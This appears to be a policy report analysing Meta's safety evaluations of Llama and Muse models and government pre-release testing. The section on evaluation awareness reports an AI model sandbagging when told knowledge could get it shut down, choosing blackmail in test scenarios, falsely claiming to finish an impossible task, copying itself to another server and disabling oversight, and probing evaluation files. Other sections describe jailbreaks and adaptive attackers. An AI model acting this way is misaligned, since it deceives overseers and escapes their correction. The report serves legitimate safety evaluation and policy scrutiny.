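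Models had not saturated CyberSOCEval in 2025, and some small ones still struggle. In *CT0* (2026), a study of a specialised security model, scores on 478 of the malware questions ranged from about 17% to 26%. These results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. The test also isn't always practical to run. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) skipped the malware questions because the logs were far too long for its models.

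A low score on these tests shows that a model is not much help to a security analyst yet. It is no evidence that the model is safe to release. Some of the same skills would help an attacker, but Meta didn't design these tests to measure how much a model helps attackers.

### Good tests and independent evaluation

CyberSecEval is a public good, with flaws. Hariharan and colleagues criticised its coding test but still called the work a useful contribution to a young field. UK AISI's *CyberSecEval_2* is the institute's own implementation of three of the tests, and Hugging Face's *CyberSecEval 2* is a public leaderboard.

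Openness also helps when Meta's own figures disagree. The abstract of the 2024 paper gives a prompt injection success rate of 26% to 41%, while its conclusion gives 13% to 47%. Meta's web page for *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) gives 25% to 50%. Anyone can run the 251 cases to check these figures, which isn't possible with Meta's private Llama 3 benchmarks.

Meta's tests are public, but that doesn't mean its models have been independently evaluated. Glazunov and Brand's replication at Google, the most revealing outside use of CyberSecEval, covered models from OpenAI and Google but not Llama. Publishing a test lets outsiders evaluate a model but doesn't oblige them to, and they can't do it before release unless Meta provides access.

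An open benchmark helps most with the question about results, one of the five that any testing arrangement has to address. Anyone who runs the tests on a released model can publish the scores without asking Meta. They can also check Meta's published scores, and so partly check its promises. But they can't see when Meta ran its tests, whether it ran others that went badly, or who approved the release. They also can't rerun the uplift study from the published code, because Meta released only the automated parts of the third version.

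Meta chose which dangers to test and wrote the questions. Because the tests are public, outsiders can change them, as Google did, but developers can also train on the questions. A model trained to refuse the 1,000 published attack requests might still help with a new one. Training on the questions matters less for CyberSOCEval, because Deason and colleagues want developers to improve their scores, and a model that gets better at analysing malware is welcome even if it learned from the test.

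An open benchmark doesn't give outsiders more access to the model either. With a closed model such as Muse Wonder, they can run the tests only on the finished product with its safeguards on.

CyberSecEval also has no pass mark, so a bad score has no set consequence. When Llama 3 405B wrote insecure code in 31% of the autocomplete tests, Meta released the model and recommended a filter called Code Shield. That was a reasonable response to that risk, but Meta alone made the decision.

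UK AISI's tests of open-weight models show what an independent evaluation adds. The institute used its own hacking tasks and simulated networks, and decided what to report. It published an estimate that the best of these models, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months.

Meta could get the benefits of both by giving such an institute an unreleased model with the refusals trained away. It would let the institute choose tasks from CyberSecEval and from the institute's own private set, and publish what it found. The evaluation would be independent even if many of the tasks were Meta's, and Meta's published code would save the institute some work.

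## Meta's safety reports on the Muse models, 2026

With the Muse models, Meta went back to publishing its safety results at length. Its Llama 4 model card had spent about a page on the most serious risks. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has more than 150 pages, describes the tests, and gives scores for rival models. Meta dated it April 28, 2026, twenty days after launching Muse Spark, so people were using the model before outsiders could read why Meta thought it was safe.

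Two further Meta reports, dated June 3 and July 9, cover Muse Spark Contemplating, a version in which several AI agents reason at length about one problem, and Muse Spark 1.1, an improved model that outside developers could build into their own products.

### Why Meta rated Muse Spark high risk

The most consequential finding concerned chemical and biological weapons. Meta's new framework required staff to assess whether releasing the model without safeguards could contribute substantially to an attack. They considered people with low or moderate skill seeking a known weapon, and well-funded experts seeking a more destructive one. Meta put off a full assessment of a third danger, experts developing new kinds of biological weapons, because Muse Spark would be available only in its Meta AI chatbot.

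The first tests measured scientific skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, Muse Spark scored 49.7%. That was well above the expert baseline and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused too many questions for its score to be comparable. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1%. That result would have been useful a year earlier, when Meta released Maverick's weights without any such results.

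In another test, Muse Spark used software tools to design pieces of DNA. It scored 54.1 out of 100 at altering sequences to evade the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. GPT-5.4 and Gemini refused this task too often for Meta to score them.

Meta acknowledged that it is hard to say what score on a general science test would show that a model could make a real attack easier, so it also tested the steps where attackers tend to get stuck. Its staff worked with the AI company Faculty and outside specialists to write 44 tasks: 15 on making chemical weapons, 16 on obtaining, producing and spreading biological weapons, and 13 on practical matters such as planning and secrecy.

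Staff ran these tasks on isolated computers with a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which lacked the usual safety training. It still refused some requests, so staff rewrote its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to allow answers to them. An AI judge then scored up to ten answers per task against a list of points from experts. Meta called a result "possibly enabling" if the answers earned, on average, at least half the points. Meta also ran three open-weight models for comparison but did not name them.

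| Tasks at or above half marks | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological weapons | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and operations | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Muse Spark reached the mark on 30 of the 44 tasks, and model A, which anyone can download, reached it on 29. A developer could have cited that result to call its model harmless. Under Meta's 2025 framework, which allowed comparison with existing AI models, a lead of one task would have looked like no uplift.

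Meta concluded that it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, and it rated the model without safeguards as high risk. A separate group of specialists reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that the model could make attacks easier. This caution was fairly easy for Meta, since a high rating only required it to put safeguards on a chatbot it controlled. The same rating would have made it much harder to publish the weights.

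The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Model A graded all the answers, including its own. Experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attack, and Meta left such mistakes out of the scores. Meta's Llama 3 study had measured what teams could plan with only the internet, but this test had no human comparison, so it is unknown how many of the 44 tasks a person with a search engine could do. On the other hand, the models had no internet access or other tools, and Meta expected Muse Spark to do significantly better with them.

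### Whether the safeguards brought the risk down

Meta now had to reduce the risk to moderate or lower before release. It relied on refusals, measures against persistent abusers and monitoring of users' behavior over time. Meta kept most details of these safeguards secret to avoid helping people evade them. This is reasonable, but it means nearly all the published evidence is about refusals.

Meta AI refused 98.0% of BioTIER's 501 requests about dangerous biology, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, about 75% for GPT-5.4 and about 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When staff disguised the requests with five well-known jailbreaks, Meta AI refused 92.6% to 99.2% of them, depending on the jailbreak. Meta AI's rates are far above the example pass marks in Meta's framework.

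But the jailbreaks were fixed templates, so they didn't show what a determined attacker could do by adapting. Meta knew this mattered, because it had built an adaptive attacker for another test in the same report. That test covered 202 varied harmful requests, such as asking for help stealing a car. Meta tried simple jailbreaks first, then more elaborate ones, and finally an AI attacker that could hold a conversation and learn from its failures. By the end, the attacks had succeeded on 52% of the requests to Meta AI in its "Thinking" mode.

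The model alone, without the product's extra safeguards, complied in only 44.6% of cases. Meta traced the difference mainly to the product's system prompt, which made the model more likely to comply in general. Before a late correction to that prompt, the product's figure had been 63%. GPT-5.4 complied in 37.6% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 31.7%, and Gemini in 81.7%.

Meta argued in its defence that its testers had a direct connection to the system, whereas real users had a chat window that Meta monitored. Automated attacks are harder through a chat window, and the test did not account for monitoring. Still, Meta could have run the same adaptive attacker on BioTIER and reported the result. In April it said it would look into adaptive attacks in chemistry and biology, but in July it again reported results only for fixed attacks in those subjects.

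Meta had strong evidence that Muse Spark refused plain requests about weapons, but much weaker evidence about how it handled skilled, patient attackers. It gave no estimate of the remaining risk. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk judged the risk to be moderate or lower, and Meta released the model. Early versions had already gone to a small percentage of users after only a preliminary assessment, with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on.

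### The change in the cyber rating

In April, Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking risk as moderate. The model solved 79.0% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each. That score triggered harder tests under Meta's framework. The security company Irregular then gave the model ten simulated network attacks, each requiring several steps on several machines. Muse Spark completed none of them in 20 attempts at each.

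Two months later, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) assumed that those results still held for the Contemplating version, and Meta didn't repeat the hacking tests. One of its reasons was that the new version would gain no meaningful advantage in hacking "for a given token budget", meaning for the same amount of text read and written. But the new version's advantage comes entirely from using much more computing, and in April Meta had found that Muse Spark solved more Cybench puzzles when it could produce more text. Meta's other, better reason was that the chat window gave users none of the tools that a hacking agent needs.

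Meta did repeat some of the other tests on the Contemplating version, and it kept every rating the same. This version was slightly better at virology (51.9%) and refused slightly fewer BioTIER requests (95.4%). Its honesty score on MASK, the test of lying under pressure, was 82.5%, down from 89.1%.

Muse Spark 1.1 was a different matter, because developers could now connect the model to their own tools through an API, an interface for software. It was also a better hacker. Meta reported these results:

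| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Some other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, one try | 65.4% | 92.9% | Claude Opus 4.8: 95.0% |
| CyberGym (reproducing real software flaws), one try | 43.5% | 59.0% | GPT-5.5: 81.8% |
| ExploitGym (turning known flaws into working attacks), one try | Not tested | 5 of 869 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 216 |
| Irregular's network attacks, 200 runs | 0 | 1 | GPT-5.5: 26% of runs |

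The figures for other developers' models mostly come from tests with different settings, so small gaps mean little, but the gap on ExploitGym is large. On this evidence, Muse Spark 1.1 was well behind the best hacking models, and one complete attack in 200 runs does not show a reliable skill.

Meta nevertheless said it could not rule out a high rating and adopted one as a precaution. That seems right, because the model got a first foothold in six of Irregular's ten scenarios, up from three, and moved further into the network in four, up from none. With only ten scenarios, it would also be hard to prove that a model is below any threshold.

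Meta tested the cyber safeguards better than the biological ones. It took 254 long, detailed requests for help with severe attacks and had a helpful-only Muse Spark 1.1 rewrite each one until a version worked or it ran out of tries. Even when this attacker could also change the developer's instructions to the target model, it succeeded on only 3.9% of the requests, or about ten. With all its safeguards on, Muse Spark 1.1 also refused 11.7% of harmless questions about security, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5.

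The API also raised the question of whether Meta now needed to carry out its assessment of new biological weapons, which it had postponed in April until a later deployment made it necessary. Meta had said then that skill with biology software matters most when users can connect such software to the model, which the API let them do. In July, Meta reported that the model had become better at evading DNA screening (63.2, up from 54.1) and found no new kinds of risk. But Meta's high rating covered only the first two dangers, and it relied on April's results for the 44 weapons tasks.

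### A model that suspects a test

Apollo Research, which ran its own tests on Muse Spark, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model.

Meta followed up by searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Staff then examined 20 evaluations and found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three. According to Meta, none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch, and most were tests from outside Meta whose materials were public.

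Suspicion of being tested may also have affected scores in the other 17 of the 20 tests. In July, Meta looked for such effects by splitting a test's runs by whether the model voiced suspicion and comparing the scores. This works only if both groups are large enough. In a test of whether Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly agrees with users, the model voiced suspicion in just 10 of 1,275 runs. It wrongly agreed 19 percentage points less often in those ten, but the margin of error ran from 49 points less often to 14 points more often. Meta correctly called the difference insignificant, but that does not show that suspicion had no effect. The comparison also misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

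This casts doubt on the reassuring results. The high rating stands, because if Muse Spark hid some of its knowledge of biology, it was even more capable than it seemed.

Meta tested for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by telling the model that knowing too much about biology could get it restricted or shut down. Muse Spark's scores on dangerous topics fell by two to four points on average, a statistically significant drop on two of six tests. Under the strongest warning, the model's reasoning showed signs of holding back in 15.2% of cases. In July, the same warning produced such reasoning in 30.1% of cases, although scores fell by less than three points. Drops of this size wouldn't make a dangerous model look safe. Apollo found a 32% rate of underperformance in a setup that stated how the scores would affect deployment.

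There is more doubt about tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model that detects that it is being tested can behave well during the test. One such test, Agentic Misalignment, puts a model in charge of a company's email and gives it a reason to resort to blackmail or worse. Muse Spark took the harmful action in 47.7% of runs. Meta accepted this rate in April because Meta AI couldn't act as that kind of agent. By July, developers could build such agents, and the rate for Muse Spark 1.1 was 1.1%.

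However, the newer model voiced suspicion in 75% of those runs. It did harm in 0.3% of the runs in which it voiced suspicion and 4.1% of the others. Even 4.1% is far below 47.7%, so voiced suspicion can't explain most of the change. Unvoiced suspicion might explain more, but Meta has no way to measure it.

Apollo's tests had the same problem. Apollo warned that the model's high awareness of being tested made it hard to tell real good behaviour from a performance. It found that Muse Spark acted covertly in 8% of cases on average, and in up to 30% when given an impossible coding task, which it falsely claimed to have finished. When a scenario gave it a strong goal and a threat of replacement, the model "often" copied itself to another server, and it tried to disable oversight at "significant rates". Meta gave no figures for those two findings, which are perhaps the most worrying in the document,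 and considered the scenarios too artificial to reveal much about real use.

Models can sometimes tell from the test itself that they are being tested. In an early version of a test for coding agents, a bug put a stray command into the prompts, and about 30% of runs showed awareness of being tested. Some agents followed the command to files about the evaluation and tried to work out how it was graded. After Meta fixed the bug, in 6 of 321 runs, Muse Spark 1.1 voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

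### What the outside testers did

Meta named far more outside contributors than it had for Llama, but they did very different jobs.

| Organisation | Role | What Meta disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Wrote or co-wrote tests of biology skills and refusals; advised on results | Scores from Meta's own runs |
| Faculty | Helped write the weapons tasks and a test of biological design; advised | Scores from Meta's own runs; the weapons tasks are secret |
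| Deloitte, Frontier Design | Advised on threats, test design and results | The general nature of the advice |
| Irregular | Wrote and ran private hacking tests | Scores and number of runs |
| Charlemagne Labs | Wrote a test of scam conversations; analysed the economics of scams | Scores and main conclusions |
| Apollo Research | Ran tests of deception, sabotage and resistance to oversight | Some figures, some findings in words only |
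| Scale AI | Ran a private jailbreak test; helped write a coding test | Scores, which Scale AI also put on its own leaderboard |
| HandshakeAI | Attacked versions of the model by hand before release | Hours, attempts and successes |
| GraySwan | Ran attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads | Success rates; for Muse Spark 1.1, it ran them before launch |

HandshakeAI's work shows what outside testers can add even when they have little freedom. Its testers spent about 149 hours and made 58 attempts to jailbreak Meta AI, nine of which worked. After Meta made changes, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had beaten earlier versions, and only two still worked. But they couldn't see the model's reasoning, and they had to cover self-harm and sexual, violent and other crimes to an agreed extent before trying anything else, including weapons.

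Irregular and Apollo came closer to independent evaluation because they designed and ran their own tests. Irregular used its own software to get the model's best performance. Meta repeated the tests with a simpler setup and found no significant difference, which is a useful check on both sets of results.

Scale AI also ran its own test, but the company is not independent of Meta, which bought 49% of it in 2025. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI division, co-founded Scale AI. The scores show no obvious sign of favouritism. In April, Scale AI found Muse Spark riskier than the GPT and Claude models it tested, and in July it found Muse Spark 1.1 less risky than either of their successors. Even so, Meta should have had someone else run a test that it presents as independent. Meta describes the work by Scale AI, Irregular and HandshakeAI without saying who paid for it.

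No outside organisation ran the tests on chemical and biological weapons, the only danger that Meta rated high in April. Specialists wrote questions, gave advice and reviewed some answers, while Meta's staff ran the model, set the pass marks and reported the scores. Meta tested Llama 3 in much the same way, though it now explains its testing far better.

### What readers can check

The reports are detailed enough for readers to catch errors, which was hardly possible with the Llama 4 card. In April, Meta wrote that Muse Spark scored 53% on the 16 biological weapons tasks, but the chart shows eight of 16, or 50%, and no whole number of 16 tasks comes to 53%. In July, Meta reported in its summary that Muse Spark 1.1 refuses 5.7% of harmless security questions without the extra safeguards, but a chart shows 10.1%. The summary and the chart give the same figures for rival models.

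On the 202 harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 44.6% for Muse Spark in April to 0.5% for Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Nearly half of that drop came from a change in scoring. Between the two tests, Meta improved its AI judge, which had been counting too many answers as harmful. Under the new judge, Muse Spark's rate was 25.2%, as Meta disclosed in a footnote.

Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100 on the scam test in April, and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1 in July on what Meta describes as the same scale. Meta wrote in July that it compared the model with open-weight models, but the chart shows GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. The newer model may have refused to play the scammer, or the scoring may have changed, but a reader can't tell which.

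None of these slips would change a rating, but they show the limits of checking a document against itself. SecureBio will share BioTIER on request, and anyone can run Cybench, but the weapons tasks that decided Muse Spark's rating are secret, as they probably should be. Only a tester with clearance to see those tasks could judge whether 50% was a sensible threshold.

### From closed to open weights

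Meta's ratings for Muse Spark apply to a closed model. In both April and June, Meta left out tests in which an attacker retrains the model, reasoning that users had no access to the weights. Its case for moderate risk relied on refusals and monitoring, which offer little protection once the weights are public. The bottleneck tests provide limited evidence of this, since testers got answers about weapons partly by changing the system prompt, which anyone who runs a downloaded model can do.

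These findings are consistent with the security concerns Wang cited as a reason to keep Meta's most advanced models closed. They make the October release of Muse Spark Open harder to explain, because Meta had rated both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 high risk before safeguards. Meta said it based the release on extra safety training and its own release thresholds, and it had not yet published the full report.

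The extra training is a weak answer, since downloaders may be able to undo it. Meta could have had better grounds. It might have removed dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that retraining doesn't easily restore it. It might also have decided that the model adds too little to what other open models already offer. The near tie with model A would support that second reason, but Meta had declined to treat the tie as an excuse in April, when much less depended on it.

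Meta could distinguish between these explanations by retraining Muse Spark Open to stop refusing, giving it the 44 weapons tasks and publishing its score next to Muse Spark's 30. A much lower score would suggest that Meta had made the model less dangerous. A score near 30 would mean that Meta had released the abilities it rated high risk in April, without the safeguards that had justified the April release.

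## Which outside testers have had access to Meta's models before release

A government institute could run that comparison on Muse Spark Open. It can keep weapons tasks secret, and its staff don't report to Alexandr Wang. But it can influence a release only if it gets the model beforehand, and there is no confirmed case of Meta giving the British or American institute early access to a model.

Private firms have had early access. HandshakeAI, for example, attacked versions of Meta AI before launch, within limits agreed with Meta. Meta has also run tests developed at universities. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes how Meta's own scientists ran PropensityBench, a test developed by a Maryland-led group, on Muse Spark before its release.

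### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Governments and leading developers, including Meta, backed a statement that they would work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented this as the end of relying on companies to assess their own models.

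The statement was not binding, and it did not commit any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date or specify what access officials would get. A developer could "work together" on testing by discussing methods with the institute, or by giving it a model on the day of its public release. Sunak had obtained a clearer commitment earlier that year from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta was not part of it. It would therefore be hard to show that Meta later broke a promise made at Bletchley.

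In April 2024, Politico reported that UK AISI still lacked early access to most of the leading models. Four people close to the matter said OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let the institute test them. Anthropic hadn't yet given the institute pre-release access either. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that the company was working out with the institute how pre-release testing might work, and called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta was behaving much like its rivals at that point, including two that had promised more.

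Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, did not deny this and gave Politico a reason. He said that AI companies couldn't be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. That is an argument for having one government tester instead of many, so Meta's later dealings with the US institute are a fair test of how seriously to take it.

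### Llama and the two institutes

Neither institute appears to have announced a test of a Llama model before its release. This is only weak evidence that no test took place, because UK AISI often did not disclose its work.

| Release | UK AISI | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Politico's sources said Meta had given no early access to its next models | No testing agreement with any developer yet |
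| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | No known early access | Still no agreements; the first came about a month later |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | No known early access | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, none announced with Meta |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | No known early access | No agreement with Meta as of June 2026, according to the New York Times |
| Muse Wonder (October 2026) | Unclear | Unclear |

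The American institute was only a few months old when Clegg spoke, so Meta's lack of an agreement for Llama 3 and 3.1 means little. The lack of any public sign that a government examined Llama 4 before its release means more. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had had agreements for seven months, and the two institutes had jointly tested a version of Claude.

Both institutes could have downloaded any Llama model on the day of its release and tested it without asking Meta, but that would have been too late to change what Meta published.

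### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024. The institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements and to work closely with its British counterpart.

On May 5, 2026, under its new name, CAISI, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

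A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

This is better access than outside testers usually get, especially when the developer has removed the safeguards. In classified settings, officials can use tasks that they could never show to a company's contractors.

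The agreements are much weaker on what must happen after a bad result. NIST describes them as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can fix the problem, dispute it or release the model anyway. CAISI doesn't have to publish its findings either.

CAISI is also more exposed to politics than to industry. Axios reported that Chris Fall became director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job. Observers had expected the Trump administration to shift CAISI's focus from safety to speeding up AI, but CAISI kept testing models. It can still catch a company's mistakes, but its priorities may change with the government's.

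### The June order and the unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a second route, after lobbying helped stop an earlier version in May. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, explains how it was meant to work.

1. By August 1, federal agencies were to develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced hacking ability.
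2. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer could ask whether a model in development was likely to qualify.
4. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk would protect it.
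5. The government and the developer would choose those partners together.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. Trump expressly ruled out using the framework to require a licence, permit or clearance before release.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. A developer could therefore fit the whole review into a period when it would have been giving the model to a few selected customers anyway.

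Officials decide which models are covered by measuring their hacking ability. This matters for Meta, which had rated Muse Spark's hacking risk as moderate and its chemical and biological risk, before safeguards, as high. A model like that might never have been covered, even though its developer thought it could contribute to a weapons attack. CAISI's own agreements are broader, covering national security risks in general.

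Officials finished the framework roughly on time, though accounts differ slightly. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). A day later, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that companies had met in Washington to review the current draft, and that it was unclear whether the text was finished. The official was in a better position to know, and CBS News later also described the framework as finalised in August. Meta attended the Washington meeting, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies.

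The White House had no plans to publish the text. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Lawmakers also attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

The White House has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model on them and an attacker might learn from them. But it could publish the rest of the framework, including the length of the review, the agencies involved and what it expects of a developer after a bad result, without revealing the questions. Until it does, a company can announce that it follows the framework and outsiders can't tell what it has agreed to do.

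### Whether Meta signed

On June 23, 2026, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review. The Times relied on four people, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) reports that officials had pressed Meta by email and that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to review. Meta did not publicly confirm what the emails contained.

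Meta didn't dispute the main point, however. A Meta spokesperson, Francis Brennan, said the company shared the goal of American leadership in "robust and secure frontier AI" and expected to sign an agreement soon (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*). This statement is the best evidence that Meta had no agreement in late June.

Calling Meta the "last holdout" exaggerates its stubbornness, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed only seven weeks earlier. Until May, Meta was one of four large developers without an American agreement. But it had launched Muse Spark in April, and in early July it released Muse Spark 1.1, which it had rated high risk before safeguards. If Meta still hadn't signed by then, it was giving outside developers a more capable model while a government test it said it welcomed had still not been arranged.

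It is unclear whether Meta has since signed an agreement with CAISI, or on what terms. Meta's attendance at the August meeting shows that it was taking part in discussions, but didn't commit it to anything. The accord that Zuckerberg signed at the White House in September is separate from a CAISI agreement, so it doesn't show whether Meta has signed one.

The same uncertainty applies to Muse Wonder, which Meta launched on October 12. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) calls the two models its most capable to date and promotes them for work as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A government tester would most want to see these models early. CAISI may well have seen them before release, since it doesn't announce every evaluation.

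In its 2026 framework, Meta promises a report on each frontier release that describes the access it gave to external evaluators. The report for Muse Wonder should state whether a government body had access to the model and, if so, when, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. Publishing those facts would settle the matter, and Meta could do so without revealing any classified results.

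By then its rivals' dealings with the government were easier to follow. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. These accounts show that the government had both models before release, but not how thorough the tests were.

### Zuckerberg's offer of unfinished models

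In his August essay, Zuckerberg proposed that developers give the government "intermediate training checkpoints", which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. Officials would use them, with help from the labs' engineers, to find weaknesses in critical systems.

Zuckerberg's essay words its proposal on sharing checkpoints more loosely than its other plans. He writes that Meta "is implementing" the new role for its board of directors, but that "frontier AI labs should" share checkpoints. He gives no date, names no model and doesn't promise that Meta will go first. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank in Washington, contrasted the essay's approach with federal screening that could last up to a month, and said it was an open question whether Meta would follow its own proposal.

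Still, the proposal goes beyond what rivals are publicly known to have promised. CAISI already tests unreleased models, but NIST's outline doesn't require companies to hand over partially trained ones. If every developer handed them over, the government would learn about upcoming models much earlier.

The five questions from the start of this report help compare the offer with a fixed testing window, such as the 45 days in Senator Warner's second bill or a compulsory version of the 30 days in Trump's order.

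| Question | Sharing unfinished models | A fixed window before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | Zuckerberg doesn't specify; his emphasis is on repairing critical systems | Officials, if the rules let them |
| Which version, and with what access? | Weights from partway through training | The finished model or something close to it; the rules must specify access |
| Who sees the results? | Not specified | Depends on the rules; publication isn't automatic |
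| What follows from a bad result? | Officials repair their systems, and the developer decides on the release | The same, unless a law lets someone stop the release |
| Who checks that promises were kept? | Hard for anyone, without a schedule | Easier, because the handover and the release both have dates |

The largest difference is which version the testers see. Developers add a great deal late in training, including much of a model's skill at using tools and working through long tasks. Suppose Orrin, the invented developer from earlier, gives officials a checkpoint in March that completes 4 of 40 simulated break-ins. Orrin then spends three months teaching the model to use hacking software and recover from its mistakes, and the version it releases in June completes 22 of the 40.

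Orrin could hand over a checkpoint in March and still leave a month for testing in June. Officials would be better off with both copies, because with only the March copy they would spend three months repairing the flaws that a fairly weak attacker could find. Seeing only the June version would show them how dangerous it is, but leave them 30 days to do anything about it.

Zuckerberg doesn't mention that an early checkpoint may answer dangerous requests freely, because developers usually train a model to refuse them late in the process. This is an advantage for testers, since such a copy is closer than the finished product to what an attacker could make from published weights. But a half-trained model may also be bad at following instructions, and testers could mistake that for a lack of knowledge.

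Zuckerberg also accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". This is a bigger concession than it looks, because officials can have an advantage over the public only if they get the model before its public release. He and the supporters of a fixed window seem to disagree mainly about who sets the length of that gap and whether it applies to every model.

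On the last two questions, a fixed window is better only if it is well written. Warner's first bill, for example, would have let the developer ignore the National Security Agency's advice. If officials can't enforce their advice, a window guarantees them time to find a problem but not that the developer will fix it.

### Why Meta might have held back

Clegg's complaint about duplicated reviews is the only reason a senior Meta executive is known to have given. It is partly fair, because each institute needs secure access, technical support and answers to its questions, and dealing with ten of them would be a real burden for a developer. But the British and American institutes dealt with this by testing Claude together, and the 2024 agreements provided for that kind of cooperation. More importantly, the complaint doesn't explain why Meta had no agreement with the American institute two years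 after Clegg called it Meta's principal partner.

Open weights don't seem to explain much of Meta's position on government testing. Meta could argue that publishing a model's weights makes a private preview for the government less necessary, because anyone can then examine the model. But Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have also published the weights of some models, though usually not their best ones, and all four accepted government testing. The argument also didn't apply to Muse Spark, the model officials were asking about in June, because it was closed when Meta launched it, as The Next Web points out.

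It also works against Meta where it does apply. Because Meta can't recall published weights, a bad result from a government tester would hurt it more than it would hurt Anthropic. That makes a company's wariness of the test understandable, but it also gives everyone else a strong reason to want it.

The release schedule didn't rule out a government review either. Axios reported on August 10 that Meta would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, and Meta published them 66 days later, on October 15. If the model was close to finished in August, the government could have had twice its 30 days to review it without delaying the release.

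The Next Web suggests that trade secrets may be another concern, since a company spending as heavily as Meta has reasons to keep its newest designs to itself. But OpenAI and Google have equally valuable designs, and they agreed to outside testing. Testers also don't always need the weights, since UK AISI has tested models on the developers' own computers.

Meta may have worried that a voluntary review wouldn't stay voluntary. In June the government ordered Anthropic, which had been working with government testers for almost two years, to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't enforce the order, so it switched both models off worldwide. A Meta executive could reasonably conclude that officials who examine a model closely are more likely to restrict it. But the government used export controls, which don't depend on a testing agreement, so staying out of CAISI's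 programme would not have protected Meta from a similar order.

Another explanation, which assumes no hidden motive, is that Meta was late. It released no frontier model between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, its AI division was new, and CAISI was rewriting its agreements that spring. This explanation fits Brennan's statement, but it becomes less convincing with every month that passes without an announcement.

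Of Zuckerberg's reasons, his dislike of a rigid timetable fits least well with what the government was offering. NIST describes CAISI's agreements as flexible and mentions no set number of days, and the June order set a maximum but no minimum. Both left the final decision on release to the developer. Meta's rivals had accepted roughly the kind of cooperation his essay recommends, three of them three months before he published it.

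## How outside researchers have scored Meta's conduct

Outsiders can't make Meta disclose its dealings with government testers, but they can grade it on what it publishes. Since 2023, academics and campaigners have listed good practices, searched for evidence that companies follow them, and scored the companies on what they found. This method is inexpensive, and a company can't block it by refusing access. Its main weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

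### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

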